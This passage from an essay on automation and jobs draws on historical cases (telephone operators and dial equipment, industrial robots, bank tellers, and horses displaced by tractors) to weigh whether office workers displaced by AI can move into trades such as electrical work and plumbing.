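Cash machines and banking apps had opposite effects on tellers' jobs because cash machines took over one task in branches that customers still wanted to visit, while apps made the visits unnecessary. Plumbers could go through the same sequence. An AI that diagnosed faults over the phone might make repairs cheaper and bring plumbers more customers, as cash machines did for tellers. If builders later fitted bathrooms with modules that a simple robot could swap, as Binder suggests, fewer customers would need a plumber.

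### The women at the switchboard

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced individual telephone operators to find out what happened to the people who used to do the job, which job counts do not show.

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Their main employer, AT&T, was the largest employer in the country. Over the next 20 years it installed dial equipment in more than half of its network, one exchange at a time. Similar towns switched at very different dates, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare places that had automated with places that had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80% immediately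 after the switch.

Historians usually struggle to follow women from one census to the next because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 telephone operators over ten years using family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in towns that still connected calls by hand.

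Where dial equipment had arrived, telephone operators were about 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be in that job ten years later. Operators over 25 suffered most. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which means that more than half of those in that age group who lost their jobs were not working. Former operators who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. A 1933 government survey reported on 78 women who had lost operator jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. The other 27 had not found work.

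The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it. More of them worked as typists, secretaries and food servers. Wage records are patchy, but Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that pay fell much. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any before, which suggests employers found new work for people who had become easier to hire. This adjustment was weaker in factory towns and during the Great Depression.

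This is the best evidence that new work can appear when a machine eliminates a common job. But automation removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in each town, and the equipment could only connect calls. The women who might have been operators became typists because no machine could yet type a letter from dictation, whereas an AI that answers a company's telephone can also write its letters.

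### Six jobs for one robot

New work was slower to appear after factories installed industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) covers 1990 to 2007. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and western European employers added 1.6. Nearly two-fifths of the robots were in the car industry, so some places were much more exposed than others. The effects were strongest around Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan, according to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*

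Places full of car factories might have lost jobs anyway, for example because of foreign competition. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe to predict where robots would go in America. They also checked that the areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990.

They found that each additional robot reduced employment in its area by about six people. That figure includes jobs lost indirectly, because workers who lost their jobs or took pay cuts spent less locally. Employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services, where some of them might have looked for work. One more robot per thousand workers lowered average local wages by 0.77%.

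The rest of the country gained a little from cheaper goods. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot reduced national employment by 3.3 jobs, and that one more robot per thousand workers cut wages by 0.42%. The national figures depend on a model of how areas trade with each other, so the local figures are more reliable.

MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs lost, or around 0.3% of American employment. Acemoglu told MIT News that people can overstate the trend. The number is small mainly because there were so few robots, but the estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot can't simply be applied to the hundreds of millions of humanoids that factories might one day build. Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that new work always appears in time, because neither employment nor pay in the affected areas had caught up to 17 years after the robots began arriving.

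### Office jobs and call centres since 2023

The newest figures suggest that office work may be starting a similar decline. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

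The report points to AI as a possible cause, but the timing calls for caution. In April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old and could do very little office work unaided. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing had become much more expensive. The estimate of 1.5 million assumes the old trend would have continued, but it might have ended even without AI. AI is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the decline, because the technology is much better now.

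The missing jobs come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. AT&T's workforce changed in a similar way. The share of telephone company operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940, as the company kept older operators for more complicated calls. Young women who could no longer start as operators took typing jobs instead. Today's graduates need a similar alternative, in work that AI cannot learn as quickly as they can.

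Call centres are an easier case to interpret, because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, October 2026). The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its contact centres and business service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026).

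Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Like the telephone operators, they went into similar work. The machine that replaced the operators couldn't do their new jobs, but a chatbot that can answer customers may soon be able to do much of a sales clerk's job too.

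### Are office workers becoming electricians?

If AI keeps improving faster than robots, the safest move would be into a trade, and trades pay well. The median electrician earned a little over $62,000 in 2024 and the median plumber about $63,000, compared with $49,500 for all workers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Construction workers on data centre projects earn more, about $81,800 according to Lichtenberg.

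But the trades are small. The Bureau counted about 819,000 electricians and 505,000 plumbers and pipefitters in 2024, or 1.3 million in total, which is already fewer than the number of white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute considers missing. The Bureau expected employment to grow over ten years by 9% for electricians and 4% for plumbers, or roughly 100,000 jobs in total. Retirements will create more openings than that, and the projection may not fully allow for the rush to build data centres. Even so, if one in ten of the people missing from white-collar work trained for these two trades, they would outnumber the projected new jobs.

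There is little sign yet that former office workers are making this move in large numbers. Some may hold jobs among the 4.4 million that the rest of the economy has added, but job counts don't show where workers came from. The experience of telephone operators and call centre workers suggests that most people look first for familiar work. An electrician's apprenticeship also usually takes four or five years, so someone who left office work in 2026 would qualify in about 2031. School leavers who choose a trade instead of an office career would be easier to miss, because they never had an office job to leave. Researchers could settle the question by linking people's employment records over time, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with the census.

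Data centres' demand for electricians may not last as long as a career. Leontief described a copper smelter that cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than 50 workers per shift. Data centres similarly need many electricians during construction and far fewer afterwards. Pay will stay high as long as companies keep building, so an apprentice who starts now is partly betting on how long the building continues.

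### What the horse lacked

Leontief expected people to run out of work, and he compared them to horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had until tractors replaced them all. American farmers and hauliers had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million by 1958.

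Leontief was wrong about human workers, at least for the next four decades. US unemployment was above 10% when his 1982 article appeared, but the blog Conversable Economist notes that it later fell to 5.5% or lower several times. The blog argues that Leontief was right to expect more inequality but paid too little attention to the new industries that technology creates. Some of his contemporaries had made the same point about new industries. John Diebold, a consultant who wrote one of the first books on automation, told Time's *The New Economy* that fears about automation surfaced in recessions and were forgotten a couple of years later.

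The comparison with horses is still useful because it shows why people could move to other work when horses could not. When machines took over ploughing, farm workers could operate a lathe or serve in a shop. Horses were valuable for pulling and carrying, and engines came to do both. A horse could still pull a plough in 1950, but the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping the horse.

Horses were expensive to keep. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, finds that farm animals ate the output of about 22% of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920, and that draft animals in cities and mines ate another 5%. Workers can sometimes keep a job by accepting lower pay, but as Leontief pointed out, a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by giving the horses fewer oats. Restrepo's ceiling on wages, the cost of replacing a worker with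 a machine, works in a similar way, and the important question is whether it is above the cost of living.

Leontief also noticed that the harvest per horse kept rising as tractors spread, so this common measure of productivity would have hidden the falling need for horses. Rising output per worker is equally poor evidence that employers will keep needing workers.

In the past, people found new work when they could still do something better or more cheaply than a machine and could get hired to do it. The second condition was a problem for the older telephone operators. There were plenty of typing jobs, but younger women got many of them. The next table applies the first condition to machines that exist now or may exist soon.

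| Worker | What the machine took over | What was left to do | Could AI or capable robots do that too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm worker | Ploughing and harvesting | Factory, shop and office work | Yes, with both AI and robots |
| Telephone operator | Connecting local calls | Typing, secretarial work and serving food | AI could do the office work, and robots might serve food |
| Bank teller | Handing out cash | Helping and advising customers in branches | Apps already do much of it |
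| Car worker | Welding and painting | Other manual and service work, with lower local wages | Mostly only with general-purpose robots |
| Horse | Pulling and carrying | Racing and riding | No, because customers want a horse |

While robots remain poor at physical work such as plumbing, office workers who lose their jobs can still move into it, even if there are not enough of those jobs for everyone. If robots could also do physical work cheaply, people would mostly be left with jobs in which customers or the law insisted on a human, roughly as horses are left with racing and riding. None of these cases shows what happens to workers when the machine that replaces them can also learn the jobs they would move to.

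Horses also did well for a long time before they lost their work. Railways opened in the United States around 1830 and made horses more useful, because horses carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules kept growing for most of a century, until lorries and tractors could do the work that trains could not. An electrician wiring a data centre in 2026 is in a similar position, but has the considerable advantage of being able to save, retrain and vote.
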